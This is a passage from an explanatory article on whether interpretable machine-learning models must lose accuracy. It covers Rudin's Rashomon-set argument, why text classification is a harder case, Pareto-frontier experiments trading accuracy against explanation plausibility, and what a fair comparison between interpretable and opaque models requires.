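The task loss rises at every step, as the theory requires. At λ = 0.05 the weight on "becomes" has dropped by more than a third, but it still outweighs the opinion word whenever the two conflict, so no label changes. At λ = 0.1 the opinion word outweighs "becomes", which now decides only the reviews without an opinion word. Accuracy falls four points on the familiar site and rises 24 on the second. At λ = 0.3 the classifier ignores "becomes" and guesses on a fifth of the reviews, which lowers accuracy on both sites. A developer with reviews from only the familiar site would have no reason to raise λ above 0.05.

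### When many models are equally accurate

Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

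Rudin's explanation uses the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a 1950 film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

all models with training loss ≤ lowest training loss + θ

where θ is a small tolerance. Classifiers A and B, which reach the same labels through "becomes" and "gimmicky", both belong to this set. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand.

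If each accurate model had an independent 1% chance of being understandable, a set of 1,000 would contain no understandable model only about once in 23,000 cases. But if no understandable model can express what the task requires, the chance is zero for every member, and a larger set doesn't help. Semenova and colleagues therefore assume that simple models can closely approximate the complex ones. They also suggest an easy test to run before searching for a simple model. If very different algorithms reach similar accuracy on a dataset without overfitting, its Rashomon set may well be large.

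Later work by Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, points to randomness in the labels as a condition that makes the set of near-best models large. Nobody can predict for certain whether a person will commit a crime within two years, so a flexible model tends to fit chance patterns in such data and do badly on held-out cases. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models comes close to the best one. The team found that simpler classes had this larger share on 19 datasets. When they added label noise to four datasets, the usual validation procedure chose shallower decision trees. Their evidence comes from tabular data, mostly with decision trees and linear models.

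Even on tabular data, the best interpretable model sometimes predicts less well than an opaque one. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one, which sums a separate curve for each feature. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which the best transparent model lost less than five points of accuracy on average. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable, so that choosing an interpretable model means losing some accuracy.

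### Why language is a harder case

Rudin's claim mainly concerns data whose features already have meaningful names, such as age or number of arrests. A film review is a string of tokens, and whether "compelling" counts for or against the film depends on the words around it. A simple formula can work only after the text has been turned into features like "praise for the acting", usually by a large network. Many useful features may also have no short name. Gao and colleagues point out that using a single number per concept limits what a model can express. Some designs therefore give each concept a list of numbers, which preserves more nuance but is harder to read.

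Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, grants that very complex networks dominate vision and language, and attributes this to the low noise in these problems. A picture of a chair, for example, always contains a chair. This explanation fits some language tasks better than others. Two people could write the same review but give different star ratings, and predicting the next token is noisier still because most sentences can continue in many ways. Yet simple models perform far worse than large networks at predicting the next token, so noise alone can't make a simple model competitive. The class of simple models must also be able to imitate the complex ones, which is doubtful for language. The text bottleneck that GPT-4 built is consistent with this, because it performed about as well as an opaque model on sentiment but worse on fake news.

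Inspectable models may be less accurate only because researchers haven't found the right designs yet. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with typical parts learned in training, such as a sparrow's throat, and are about as accurate as the networks they came from. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls the trade-off "an artefact of model design". It requires a model to use concepts as its users do, to base its output only on those concepts, and to combine them simply enough for people to follow. It reports that language models built on this theory perform as well as opaque ones. However, the models were tiny, and the interpretable ones had between 4.92 and 9.78 million parameters while the opaque baseline had 4.21 million, so their extra size could have hidden a loss in performance.

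### Tracing the best compromises

Most experiments report one or two settings of λ. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, instead treat accuracy and plausibility as two goals and look for the whole range of good compromises. Their total loss is

w₁ × task loss + w₂ × rationale loss, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

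which is the usual objective with λ = w₂/w₁. The rationale loss doesn't involve an explanation at all. It gives the classifier only the words that a person marked, as if they were a complete text, and compares the resulting score for the correct label with the scores from random words of the same text:

rationale loss = −log( e^(score of marked words) / sum of e^(score) over marked and random words )

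Suppose the model gives "gimmicky" on its own a score of 2 for "negative", and gives two randomly picked words, "it" and "of", 0 each. The loss is −log(7.39 / 9.39) = 0.24. If all three words had the same score, the loss would be 1.10. Resck and colleagues chose this form of loss to keep the model from learning to manipulate an explanation tool.

A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model improves on one goal without doing worse on the other, and the frontier consists of all such models. To trace it, Resck and colleagues used a 1978 algorithm called NISE (non-inferior set estimation). It starts from two known solutions and chooses weights for the two losses that give both solutions the same weighted total. For example, if one model has losses of 0.3 and 1.0 and another has 0.7 and 0.2, the weights ⅔ and ⅓ give both a total of 0.53. Training with these weights might find a third model with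 losses of 0.4 and 0.4 and a total of 0.40. NISE then repeats the step between neighbouring solutions, which focuses the search where the frontier is still uncertain. They found 30 models per frontier this way.

A weighted sum can reach every compromise only if both losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. To ensure this, the team froze the language models and trained only the final classification layer. They used two small relatives of BERT (DistilBERT and BERT-Mini) and a classifier based on word frequencies. The data were 13,749 hateful or normal posts from HateXplain, 1,800 film reviews and 16,330 positive or negative tweets. For plausibility, they measured how well LIME's ranking put the marked words first, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares one chosen model per frontier with ordinary training, in percentage points:

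| Data | DistilBERT: accuracy | Plausibility | BERT-Mini: accuracy | Plausibility | Word frequencies: accuracy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.84 | +2.46 | −9.35 | +6.96 |
| Film reviews | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.28 | +0.39 | +0.56 | +0.85 |
| Tweets | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.24 | +0.40 |

Both measures improved in five of the nine cases. This is possible because these are results on new texts rather than training losses. The one large loss of accuracy came from a model trained with w₁ = 0.002 (λ of about 500), which gave the full texts almost no weight in training.

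The gains in plausibility are also small. On film reviews, DistilBERT's score rose from about 11.4 to 11.9, so its explanations still bore little resemblance to the human marks. The accuracy changes there are all multiples of 0.28 points, which implies a test set of 360 reviews and differences of one or two reviews. On hateful posts, about half of the explanations were already perfect, and plausibility rose by 3.3 points among the rest. The size of the gain also depends on the explanation tool. For a larger BERT, the same chosen model gained 2.5 points with LIME and 8.8 with SHAP.

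For DistilBERT on hateful posts, sufficiency improved by 0.25, while comprehensiveness got worse by 0.03. The gain in sufficiency may partly reflect the training, which included texts cut down to the marked words. On a version of the data with three labels, Resck and colleagues also compared their method with one that trains BERT's attention to match human marks. Their method scored slightly higher on plausibility (73.0 against 72.0) and slightly lower on accuracy (66.5% against 67.5%).

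To test the effect on unfamiliar data, they took the DistilBERT trained on HateXplain and applied it to HatEval, a collection of tweets that focuses on hate speech against specific groups:

| Model | Accuracy on HateXplain | Plausibility on HateXplain | Accuracy on HatEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen compromise | −0.8 | +1.1 | +0.47 |
| More weight on performance out of domain | −3.64 | +0.97 | +1.32 |

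As in the invented example, the model gains on new data and loses on familiar data, but here it loses more than a point for each point it gains. Resck and colleagues picked these compromises by eye from plots of test results, which probably makes the compromises look better than they are. Training changed only the last layer, so it could reweight what the frozen network provides but couldn't remove a shortcut from it. The researchers suggest that removing shortcuts would require updating most of the weights.

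### What a fair comparison requires

Comparisons can hide a real loss of accuracy. Suppose accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 36 runs will then be about 1.1 points above average. If researchers try 36 settings of a new method, report the best, and run the ordinary model only once, that difference is enough to hide a true loss of one point. A poorly trained baseline can also hide a loss. This may have happened with VMASK, whose small gain in classifying question types disappears when it is compared with a stronger BERT. Comparisons can also be biased against interpretable models. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

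Researchers should therefore give both models the same data, the same amount of tuning and several random starts. They should choose λ on validation data and report accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar sources, since either figure alone can mislead.

Compute is the most important thing to hold equal when comparing language models. Matching training steps or tokens isn't enough, because an interpretable model may need more arithmetic per token, as CoCoMix does. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs came closest to a fair test by fixing compute budgets, but they did not train a copy of Steerling-8B without concepts. They expect the concept module to hold less than 1% of the parameters in frontier models, so it should add little to model size, regardless of how it affects accuracy. Weight-sparse models are clearly at a disadvantage, because they need far more compute than comparable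 dense models.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that building an interpretable model as accurate as an opaque one takes considerable subject expertise, so interpretability trades off against specialist work instead of accuracy. Rudin accepts this trade-off, and argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Training can also take longer, as it did with Liu and Avci's penalty.

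Having people mark words is a further expense, which Resck and colleagues regard as unavoidable when a model has to learn from people's explanations. A fair test would spend the same annotation budget on extra labelled texts for the ordinary model. Joshi and colleagues compared the two approaches for equal annotation time and found that marking words helped more than labelling extra texts on new sources.

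Rudin also proposes that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would at least make them try those methods. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions, with exceptions such as when nobody has a practical way to build one.
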